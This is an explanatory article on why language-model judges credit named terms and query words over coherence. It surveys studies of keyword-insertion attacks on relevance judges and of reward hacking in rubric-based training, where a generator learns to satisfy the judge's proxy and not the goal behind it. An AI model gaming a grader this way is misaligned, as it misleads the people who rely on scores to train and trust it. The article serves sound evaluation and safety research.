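# Why language-model judges reward named elements over coherence

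## How a language model grades a text

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that scores a text or compares it with another. The text usually comes from a second language model, called the generator. Companies and researchers use judges to rank chatbots, check search results and, increasingly, supply the reward used to train new models. These uses depend on the score reflecting the quality of the text, which it often does. But judges also give credit for an expected term, fact or stock phrase, even when the text around it is wrong or incoherent. A generator trained on such scores will produce more of whatever earns credit.

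Before language models were used as judges, the standard automatic metrics were BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, which count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference text. This works tolerably when good answers resemble one another, but it fails on open questions, where two excellent answers may share almost no phrases. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, add that overlap metrics often miss fluency, logical coherence and creativity. Human graders notice these qualities but are slow and expensive, so Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tried GPT-4 in their place. They wrote 80 multi-turn questions, ran a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots, and found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people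 matched each other. This leaves open how much a language model still relies on counting words when it grades a text.

People now use language models as judges when they have more texts than human graders can handle. HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 separate grading criteria, too many for a team of doctors to apply again to every new model. In search evaluation, the setting of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges label how relevant a passage is to a query. Developers also use judges to tune prompts by trying two wordings of an instruction and keeping the one whose results score higher. Training is the use with the largest consequences, and it is no longer a niche use. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) classifies nearly twenty methods that turn written grading criteria into a training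 signal for text, images, audio and software agents.

### What the judge receives and returns

The judge's prompt contains the task (such as a user's question), the text to grade, instructions about what to value, and sometimes a reference answer. The judge returns a number, a choice, or a yes or no, usually with an explanation and occasionally with advice on improving the text. Li and colleagues fit the whole field into this scheme.

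The optional reference can greatly improve grading. When GPT-4 graded pairs of answers to ten maths questions, seeing each pair in both orders, it passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the failures to 6, and a reference solution reduced them to 3. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misgraded when Zheng and colleagues posed it separately, but the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it. These counts are dated because GPT-4 is an old model, but a judge can still misgrade a problem it is able to solve when the prompt contains a plausible text.

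### One question, two answers

Suppose a person who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a headache. One invented answer explains:

> It's better not to take ibuprofen with warfarin. Warfarin makes your blood slower to clot. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining, and it makes platelets, the cells that plug a wound, less able to stick together. So a bleed is more likely to start and harder to stop. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice for a headache, but it's worth checking the dose with your doctor or pharmacist.

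Another lists:

> With warfarin and ibuprofen, important factors include clotting, platelets, the stomach lining and the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is another important factor. Always talk to your doctor or pharmacist.

The listing answer contains nearly every medical term in the explaining answer, but the person reading it still does not know whether to take the tablet.

A surface feature is a property that a reader can check at one spot in a text, whether or not the text makes sense. The word "platelets" and the stock phrase "talk to your doctor" are both surface features. Coherence is the degree to which the parts of a text fit together in meaning, logic and order. In the explaining answer, the sentences before the word "so" give the reasons for the sentence it opens. The nouns in the listing answer could be shuffled with no loss to the reader.

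### Score, comparison, rubric

The simplest format is a single score. In a typical template, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge rates one response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, giving its reasoning before the number. This is a holistic judgement, meaning that it covers the whole text without a list of criteria for the particular task. The explaining answer might get a 9. The listing answer could get almost anything from 3 to 7, depending on whether the judge detects that it leaves the question unanswered or mainly that it mentions the right topics. Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

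In a comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. A prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) tells the judge to consider depth and level of detail, and a few lines later not to let length influence the verdict. These instructions are hard to follow together because detail adds length. For the warfarin question, a comparison probably favours the answer that explains, since the missing advice is conspicuous next to a text that gives it. The drawback is the number of pairs, as eight systems make 28 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Comparisons can also disagree with single scores. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give one text a 5 and another a 4 and then fail to prefer the first in a direct comparison, and that its preferences can run in a circle.

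The third format splits the judgement into criteria. A criterion is one statement, such as "names two side effects", that the judge marks as met or not met. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for one task, and a program combines the marks into a score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say that with criteria this small, the judge answers "whether" rather than "how much". They trace a shift from overall scores, which dominated until about 2023, to explicit criteria, which were used first for evaluation and then for training. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, but elsewhere a language model often drafts them from a reference answer.

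Here is a rubric that somebody in a hurry might write for the warfarin question, with invented verdicts.

| Criterion | Explaining answer | Listing answer, generous judge | Listing answer, strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | met | met | met |
| Mentions the effect of ibuprofen on platelets | met | met | not met |
| Mentions the stomach lining | met | met | met |
| Names paracetamol as an alternative | met | met | not met |
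| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | met | met | met |
| Criteria met | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The generous judge mistakes the word "platelets" for a statement about what ibuprofen does to them, and "another important factor" for a recommendation. The strict judge makes no mistakes, but still gives three fifths of the marks to an answer that leaves the person no better informed. A sixth criterion, "advises against taking ibuprofen", would help, and a competent doctor would probably include it, but the listing answer could earn that mark too by adding one sentence.

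Real grading prompts try to be strict. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one that requires an explanation and a true-or-false verdict on every criterion. The text must satisfy every part of a criterion, except that when the criterion gives examples after "such as" or "including", one example is enough. In the illustration provided, a criterion about saving electricity lists thermostat settings, LED bulbs and unplugging idle devices, and a response that mentions only the bulbs meets it. The exception is reasonable because good advice shouldn't fail for being short, but it requires the judge to distinguish examples from requirements repeatedly and quickly.

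*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gives the usual reasons for using rubrics. The verdicts are more detailed and easier to inspect, the order of answers can't affect the verdict because the judge sees only one, and nobody has to decide what separates a 6 from a 7. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparisons are central to collecting preferences, while scoring texts one at a time matters most for reward models, rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

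### From score to reward

Reinforcement learning can use a judge's scores to train a generator. The generator writes several answers to the same question, and the judge scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the generator so that answers like the high scorers become more probable and answers like the low scorers less so, and repeats this for thousands of questions. The generator gets no information about why an answer scored well. If the judge gives both the listing answer and the explaining answer five out of five, training does not push the generator toward one over the other.

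The scoring format affects how well a model learns from a judge. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on medical questions, with sixteen attempts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and varied the scoring format. The model trained on plain 1-to-10 scores reached 23.9% on a held-out part of HealthBench. The result was 31.7% when the judge's prompt included a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge read a rubric before giving one overall score. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which gave the rubric-trained model an advantage. In a separate experiment on multiple-choice science questions, which removed that advantage, the gain from rubrics over plain scores was at most 7% in relative terms.

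Whatever the format, the score is a proxy reward, a measurable number that training raises in place of the quality it should track. Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while that quality stalls or falls. This can happen without any intent to cheat. As Mahmoud and colleagues point out, a generator in this setting learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, regardless of the goal behind the rubric.

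### Length, position and the judge's own work

Judges are also known to favour longer texts, texts in a particular position, and texts from their own model family. These biases are easy to confuse with one another and with the tendency to credit named elements, but each can be tested separately. Padding the text tests for length bias, swapping the order tests for position bias, and changing the judge tests for bias towards its own model family. Keeping the terms but breaking the connections between them tests whether a judge is crediting named elements.

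Length is the hardest feature to separate from quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and inserted a reworded copy of each list before the original, lengthening the answers without adding information. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude each preferred the longer version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found a milder preference for length when it compared twelve judges with human annotators in seven languages. The judges picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and the humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap between judges and humans disappeared when the two responses were close in length and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other.

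Padding does not raise scores in every system. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), an LLM-based scoring system gave no extra credit for meaningless filler, and repeated text generally lowered its scores. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that, with search judges, expanding a barely relevant passage raised its relevance label, but expanding a highly relevant one could lower it.

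Longer answers usually contain more, so it is hard to tell whether a judge is rewarding length or content. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared concise, default and detailed answers to clinical cases from two models. The median answer from one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to about 1,900. Scores rose with length in both models, as one would expect when every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion. Some of that gain may be deserved. In the warfarin example, the listing answer is about half as long as the explaining one, so its length cannot be why a judge prefers it.

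Position bias mainly affects comparisons. When the twelve judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study saw each pair of responses in both orders, they chose whichever response came first both times in 15.0% of cases on average, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The rate of choosing the first response both times varied widely, from 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 45.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Running each comparison twice with the order swapped exposes most of this bias. Position can also affect rubric grading. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that when a rubric lists possible scores, judges lean towards options at certain places in the list.

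Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor text it wrote itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 real questions from clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each question, with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked that same answer, and all eight judges showed the effect. Because the judges were ranking the same answers, differences in answer quality cannot explain the gap. Self-preference also persists under strict yes-or-no criteria. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas", and found that some judges were over 50% more likely to pass a failing text when they had written it themselves.

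## What happens when only the words of the question are added

Search evaluation, where a judge labels how relevant a passage is to a query, offers the cleanest test of whether judges give credit for words alone. The experimenter knows in advance that the words that might attract undeserved credit are those in the query. Adding them to an irrelevant passage makes it no more useful, so any rise in its relevance label is an error.

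Most of these experiments use a scale from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A passage gets 0 if it has nothing to do with the query and 1 if it seems related but doesn't answer it. It gets 2 if it has some answer, perhaps unclear or buried among other material, and 3 if it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. When researchers need a yes or no, they count 2 and 3 as relevant and 0 and 1 as not relevant.

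### Nonsense that contains the question

In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024) had nine models label about 4,200 passages that NIST's assessors had already judged. The assessors considered 33% relevant. GPT-4, asked to reply with only a number, accepted 53%, and Cohere's Command-R+ accepted 84%. When the researchers read through the disagreements, they noticed that the wrongly accepted passages often contained the words of the query but nothing useful to the person searching.

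A passage with many of the query's words is also more likely to be about the right topic, so this doesn't show that the words caused the errors. To test that, the researchers built passages in which the query's words were no evidence of relevance. For each of 53 queries, they drew 100 random words from a standard collection of American English and inserted the query at a random point. For the query "do goldfish grow", an invented example might begin "committee yellow beneath do goldfish grow seven rather barn". In another version, they scattered the query's words separately through the nonsense. They also added the query to real passages in the same two ways, using 50 passages for each combination of model and prompt. Both NIST and the model had previously rejected all of these passages. The correct label for every altered passage was 0.

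GPT-4 gave the top label, 3, to about 26% of the random-word passages that contained the whole query (roughly 14 of 53). With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be between 16% and 40%, but even 16% would be bad for meaningless text. GPT-4 mislabeled passages less often when the query's words were scattered than when the query was intact.

The 26% comes from a basic prompt containing the scale and a request for a number. GPT-4 was less susceptible to the nonsense under two longer prompts. With one, the judge has to explain its reasoning before it gives the label. With the other, it has to imagine writing a report, and rate how well the passage matches the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it is before giving a score. The explanation prompt may have just made GPT-4 stricter about everything, since GPT-4 accepted only 31% of the ordinary passages under it. General strictness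 doesn't explain the result for the report prompt, under which GPT-4 accepted 57% of the ordinary passages, slightly more than under the basic prompt, but gave the top label to less of the nonsense.

The real but irrelevant passages received undeserved labels more often than the random words did, though usually only a 1 ("seems related but does not answer"). This is much easier to excuse than giving random words the top labels. A search system had returned these passages for the query, and the description is not absurd once the query has been added to them.

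Most of the nine models made errors of both kinds. GPT-4o was the most notable exception and was especially resistant to the random words. Lengthening the nonsense to 200 or 400 words led GPT-4 to make more errors but had no consistent effect on the other models. The GPT-4 version tested dates from June 2023 and the GPT-4o version from May 2024, so the 26% is weak evidence of how a good judge would perform today.

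### Agreement with people is a weak safeguard

Developers usually vet a judge by checking how well its labels agree with human ones. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 agreed with NIST's assessors on 73% of passages. Two judges who accepted 53% and 33% of passages at random would agree on about 49%, so kappa is 0.24 / 0.51, or about 0.47. Kappa for the explanation prompt is roughly 0.5, so the two prompts are nearly equivalent by this measure, although GPT-4 was clearly easier to fool with the basic one.

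Alaofi and colleagues compared kappa with the error on the insertion tests across all 27 combinations of model and prompt. They measured error as the average distance from the correct label, which is always 0, so the error equals the average label. For example, a judge that gave 26% of passages a 3 and the rest a 0 would have an error of 0.78. The correlation between kappa and error was −0.678. Judges that agreed more with people tended to have lower error, but squaring the correlation shows that agreement accounts for only about 46% of the variation in error. The 27 points also aren't independent, because each model appears three times.

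A judge can have a high kappa despite this weakness because ordinary test sets don't include nonsense passages with the query pasted in. In ordinary passages, the query's words often appear alongside a useful answer, so a judge that relies partly on those words will be right much of the time.

### An answer without the words, and the words without an answer

Pasting the query into a passage adds its words, but it also adds a question, which a judge might mistake for a heading or a sign of the passage's topic. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* uses a finer design, adding a single sentence to the front of passages that both human assessors and the judge had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", it uses these three sentences:

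| Sentence added | Contains the query's words | Answers the query |
|---|---|---|
| "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", under suitable conditions | no | yes |
| A remark that the terms "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping | yes | no |
| "do goldfish grow" | yes, as the full query | no |

A judge that went purely by meaning would raise its label above 0 only for the sentence about cyprinids, the fish family that includes goldfish, while a judge that only matched words would raise it only for the other two sentences. The researchers tested four small models that anyone can download and run: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

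The models differed a lot. Gemma gave the word-grouping remark about the same labels as the real answer, and it labeled most irrelevant passages perfectly relevant when they began with the full query. Qwen mostly labeled the word-grouping remark 0, and both Qwen and Mistral were fairly resistant to the full query. Gemma is the smallest of the three, but size may not be the reason, because it also comes from a different developer and was trained differently.

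Most of the models gave the answer that avoided the query's words a 1 or a 2, and rarely a 3. The researchers interpret this as under-crediting. The 1s support this interpretation, because a 1 means that the passage doesn't answer the query. The shortage of 3s is weaker evidence, because one good sentence in front of an irrelevant passage is close to the scale's own description of a 2, an answer hidden among other material. The paraphrase is also unusually hard, since a small model, or even a person, might not connect "orange cyprinids" with goldfish. The design doesn't include a fourth sentence, such as "Goldfish grow throughout their lives", which would have shown how much the expected words add to a real answer.

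These judges often rated passages too highly even without any insertions. On the four-point scale, they rated between 45% and 67% of ordinary passages above the human label and only 5% to 12% below it. A developer could not catch the errors by discarding low-probability labels. On one of the two test sets, Gemma's average probability for its label was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one.

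### Words in ordinary passages

Passages of random words are artificial, so it matters whether the same tendency affects normal text. Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, went back to the unaltered passages and counted how many of the query's words each one contained. The irrelevant passages that GPT-4 correctly rejected contained 69% of the query's words on average, while those it wrongly accepted contained 80%. All nine models showed a statistically significant difference in this direction. For GPT-4o the figures were 71% and 81%, almost the same gap as for GPT-4, although GPT-4o had resisted the random-word passages. Word counts can't distinguish between two possible explanations. GPT-4o may still rely on matching words when a passage is close to the topic, or passages that share more words with the query may be closer to being relevant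 and therefore harder for any judge to assess.

Errors in the other direction, where models reject relevant passages, fit the goldfish result. The relevant passages that GPT-4 rejected contained 67% of the query's words, compared with 74% for the ones it accepted. The difference between rejected and accepted passages was significant for five of the nine models.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found contrary evidence when they tested Llama-3.1-8B on whole Wikipedia articles. They used BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, to score the word overlap between the query and irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100. The overlap was only weakly related to how relevant the model rated the articles, with rank correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two collections. They conclude that query words are not strongly associated with the model's false positives.

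This contradicts the insertion tests less than it seems to. Articles that reach the top 100 probably all share many words with the query, and a correlation shrinks when word overlap varies little. The study also compares existing articles, whereas the insertion tests change the words and check whether the label changes. Still, Llama-3.1-8B accepted about 70% of these irrelevant articles, and word overlap explains little about which ones, so some of these errors must have other causes.

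If judges credit matching words, they should favour search systems that work by matching words. Alaofi and colleagues checked this with 163 systems entered in TREC's 2021 and 2022 evaluations, scoring each system once with human labels and once with labels from each model. Nearly every system scored higher with the models' labels, but traditional systems, which include keyword matching, gained almost twice as much as those built on neural networks. But the traditional systems were also worse. They return more irrelevant passages, so a lenient judge has more chances to raise their scores. When the researchers compared 13 traditional systems with the five neural ones of similar quality, the gap narrowed but persisted for every judge except GPT-4o, which favoured the neural systems. They call this result inconclusive because it rests on only five neural systems.

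The order of the systems hardly changed. For the 2021 systems, GPT-4's labels and the human labels agreed on which of two systems was better in about 96% of pairs. An error that raises every system's score largely cancels out of a ranking. It wouldn't cancel in the same way if the judge's scores were used as a training reward, because the generator can change how many of the words that earn credit it uses.

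### How far stronger judges resist

The problem has almost disappeared for crude insertions. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a prompt from the earlier GPT-4 study. They inserted whole queries or just their main words into unrelated real passages and scrambled words, at different positions and up to three times. GPT-4o gave the top label to at most 0.2% of the passages in any setting, and a 2 or 3 to at most 1%.

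Llama-3.1 8B, a much smaller model, gave the top label to at most 0.8% of passages. But when the query's main words came at the end of a scrambled passage, it gave a label of 2 or 3 to 22.3% of passages, compared with 1.2% when the same words came at the start. Tamber and Lin don't explain the difference. A developer who tested only with the words at the start would have missed the problem.

Both judges did far better than the ranking models inside search engines. One such model, BGE-base, compares numerical representations of the query and the passage. When the query appeared three times in front of scrambled words, BGE-base ranked that text above every genuine passage in the collection 43.5% of the time. Language-model judges evidently do more than this kind of matching.

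GPT-4o rarely credited passages that had the query's words but no answer, but it was much less strict about unrelated material around an answer. Tamber and Lin put a random, unrelated sentence in front of passages that did answer the query, and GPT-4o still rated 53.2% of them a 3, or perfectly relevant. It gave 97.9% a 2 or a 3. A 2 is reasonable because the answer is still present, but a passage that opens with an unrelated sentence is no longer "dedicated to the query", as a 3 requires. Adding a second unrelated sentence slightly raised the share of 3s, to 55.7%.

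Added query words still affect some newer models. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) added query phrases in eight languages to passages from TREC's 2022 collection. Their judges were two mid-sized open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. With the phrase in English, the false-positive rate rose from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS and from 26% to 38% for Qwen. Depending on the language, the rate with the added phrase was between 25% and 31% for GPT-OSS and between 30% and 38% for Qwen. The paper also gives lower starting rates elsewhere, 19% for GPT-OSS and 23% for Qwen, which would make the increases about three points larger.

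Phrases translated into Russian, Thai or Vietnamese misled GPT-OSS more than the same kind of phrase in English. The judge can't have been matching strings of letters, because Thai and English don't share an alphabet. It presumably recognised that the added phrase restated the query and treated this as a sign of relevance. "Word matching" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this behaviour, and a filter that looks for repeated words would miss a translated phrase.

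The choice of passages may help explain why these results differ from GPT-4o's near-perfect record. Tamber and Lin used text with no connection to the query, while Vo and colleagues used passages from a search collection, many of which were probably already on the right topic. A few extra words can be enough to get a borderline passage judged relevant, but not a passage on an unrelated topic. Alaofi and colleagues saw the same difference in 2024, when real irrelevant passages caused more errors than random words did, though the errors were smaller. However, the studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

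Insertion tests can also make a stricter judge look better than it is. They contain only texts that should score 0, so a judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In Saha and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly accepted about 22% of the highly ranked irrelevant articles in one collection, compared with 70% for Llama-3.1-8B. But it also rejected 39% of the relevant articles, compared with 10% for Llama, so part of the improvement came from rejecting more articles overall.

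Neither of the 2026 insertion studies tested any of the most capable models available. Given how GPT-4o performed in 2024, the strongest current judges should have little trouble with random words, but it is less certain how they would handle near misses. Many judges are weaker models, because cost matters when there are thousands of texts to grade. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o-mini to supply their training rewards.

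### People match words too

All these studies measure models against human assessors, but matching words can sway people too. Alaofi and colleagues make this point, citing work from 2008 on how an evaluator's knowledge of a subject affects relevance judgements, from 2018 on what readers attend to while judging, and from 2020 on the strategies of paid crowd workers. They don't consider the weakness unique to language models. People can also be inconsistent in other ways, as when an assessor rates a passage very relevant, then finds a better one and judges similar passages more harshly afterwards. A model that labels each passage separately doesn't have this problem.

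We don't know how people would do on the insertion tests themselves. Alaofi and colleagues never showed the altered passages to human assessors, and Vo and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether people are susceptible. An attentive person seems very unlikely to call a hundred random words a perfect answer because the query appears in the middle of them. But a tired crowd worker might make a similar mistake with a plausible passage on roughly the right topic, so the difference between people and models could be small on such passages.

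If NIST's assessors sometimes accepted a passage because it contained the right words, a model that made the same mistake would have counted as correct, and the comparisons on ordinary passages would understate how much the model relies on wording. The random-word tests avoid this problem because nobody needs an assessor to tell that the passages are meaningless.

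## How judges decide that a required element is present

In search evaluation, a judge can mistake a text that repeats the words of the query for one that answers it. A judge grading with a rubric can make the same mistake with the words of each criterion. For example, if the criterion is "Mentions the effect of ibuprofen on platelets", a text containing "ibuprofen" and "platelets" resembles a match even if it doesn't state the effect.

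### Marking one criterion

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge's task as a function that takes an instruction, a response and a criterion, and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The task involves reading the criterion, searching the response, deciding what counts as a match and writing a verdict. A language model may not carry out these steps separately or in that order.

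To read a criterion correctly, a judge must work out everything it demands. "Explains" requires more than "mentions", and the grading prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) includes a reminder that "exactly", "at least" and "every" are not interchangeable. A judge can also answer a different question from the one in the criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed example from a real case. A user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the criterion is whether the assistant avoids quoting its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses, but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passes the response because the assistant revealed no secrets, although the criterion was about quoting hidden instructions.

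Finding a required element is trivial in a four-sentence answer about warfarin but hard in a long document. The research reports in Peng and colleagues' test set average 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the records of coding assistants at work average 49,400. One sentence can settle some criteria, but others depend on the whole text. In one case, the criterion required combining similar software tests into a single reusable test. GPT-5.4 found some tests written that way and passed the work, overlooking others that were still repetitive. Asking the judge to quote its evidence helps a person check the verdict, but quoting a passage doesn't show that it meets the criterion, as Nagl (2026) points out in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers.

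Credit for named elements mostly arises in matching, where the judge has to accept a paraphrase and reject a near miss. Peng and colleagues gave their human annotators written rules for this. Equivalent wording passes, but a text on a related topic fails if it omits a required qualifier, number or conclusion. The annotator also needs positive evidence, so a claim that merely seems plausible doesn't count. These rules are hard to apply together. A judge should accept "makes the cells that plug a wound less able to stick together" for the effect on platelets, but a slightly more tolerant judge would wrongly accept "platelets are an important factor" too.

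Whether the judge writes its verdict or its explanation first also matters, because a language model produces text from left to right. One format in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) puts the verdict first, so the explanation can only justify a verdict already written. Pan and colleagues had judges give their reasons first and found that explicit reasoning improved accuracy, as did marking one criterion at a time instead of a whole list. The order probably matters less for recent models that reason at length before answering.

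Judges vary greatly in how accurately they assess single criteria. Pan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and on unmet ones, so guessing would score 50%. On their hard set, which contains only criteria on which four other judges had disagreed, GPT-4o scored 56.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but the answers counted as correct were those on which o3 and one other model agreed. Those answers matched human verdicts on only 85.0% of a sample from the whole benchmark, so differences among the top scores mean little.

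Peng and colleagues' test is a better measure of the strongest judges because people supplied all the labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 94.7% on the research reports and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which the researchers settled by rechecking every disagreement. The best judges are therefore about as accurate as a careful person, at least on clear criteria. The test excluded the roughly 6% of criteria that the researchers found ambiguous or impossible to verify.

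### Two training judges and a panel

The judges that supply training rewards are often cheaper and weaker than these. Mahmoud and colleagues studied what a weaker judge gets wrong. They used medical and science questions, each with its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. They trained generators with two judges, a weak one, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which never supplied rewards, then checked the verdicts. Every judge received the same grading prompt, texts and criteria, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the judge.

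Before training the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the researchers had it answer 1,000 questions in each field. They compared several candidate judges' verdicts on these answers with the panel's majority vote. In the table, a false positive is a criterion that the candidate marks as met but the panel marks as not met, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Candidate judge | Agreement, medical | Agreement, science | False positives, medical | False positives, science | False negatives, medical | False negatives, science |
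|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 93.0% | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 90.4% | 7.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 84.8% | 7.7% | 13.0% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
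| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

All seven candidates gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so a judge's three figures for one field add up to about 100. Measuring false positives this way makes them look less serious than they are. Suppose the panel accepts 30 of every 100 science criteria, roughly the share of points that it gave this model before training. GPT-4o-mini correctly credits 25.6 of those 30 and misses 4.4. It also credits 19.8 that the panel rejects, so about 44% of the credit it gives is false. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share is about 17%. On this assumption, a judge that rejected every criterion would agree with the panel 70% of the time, only six points less than GPT-4o-mini and slightly more than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

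These figures treat the panel as correct. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, but three judges can agree and be wrong, so Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts. The experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field, on answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The measure was macro-F1, which averages this score over the "met" and "not met" verdicts:

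F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the fraction of the judge's "met" verdicts that the experts agree with, and recall is the fraction of the experts' "met" verdicts that the judge reproduces. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports calling it the weak judge. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel, so these scores give little reason to assume that the panel is right when it refuses credit that GPT-OSS-120B gives. Mahmoud and colleagues count a false credit only when all three panel members reject the criterion, which should remove many doubtful cases. They score this unanimous signal at 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, but don't separately report how often the experts agree with a unanimous rejection.

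A score of about 80 may be close to the best anyone could achieve, because experts also disagree with one another. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians judged the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51. Peng and colleagues' two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4%, after ambiguous criteria were removed and the annotators were trained on shared rules. The two studies used different materials, but unclear criteria probably cause much of the disagreement among physicians.

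Judges may also make the same mistakes, which a panel can't expose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing text. When Jev confidently disagreed with the human labels, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Yet Peng and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records.

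These results are compatible. If overlap means the number of errors two judges share divided by the number made by either, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4% and 7% at those models' accuracy. The strongest judges therefore share more errors than expected by chance, but most of their errors are not shared. Rao and Callison-Burch also selected the cases where one system was most confident, and many of their criteria use a rating scale, on which a judge and a human rater can differ without either being clearly wrong. Agreement among all three judges on a panel is good evidence, though weaker than agreement among three independent judges.

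A judge and a human can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether medical answers left out anything important. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. In one example, the clinician wanted a warning against weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the judge wanted a mention of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition. Narrow criteria make such mismatches less likely, but agreement figures still can't show whether a judge marked a criterion as met because of the right sentence.

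*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) found that training with the judge that agreed most closely with the reference did not always produce the best generator.

### What the false credits have in common

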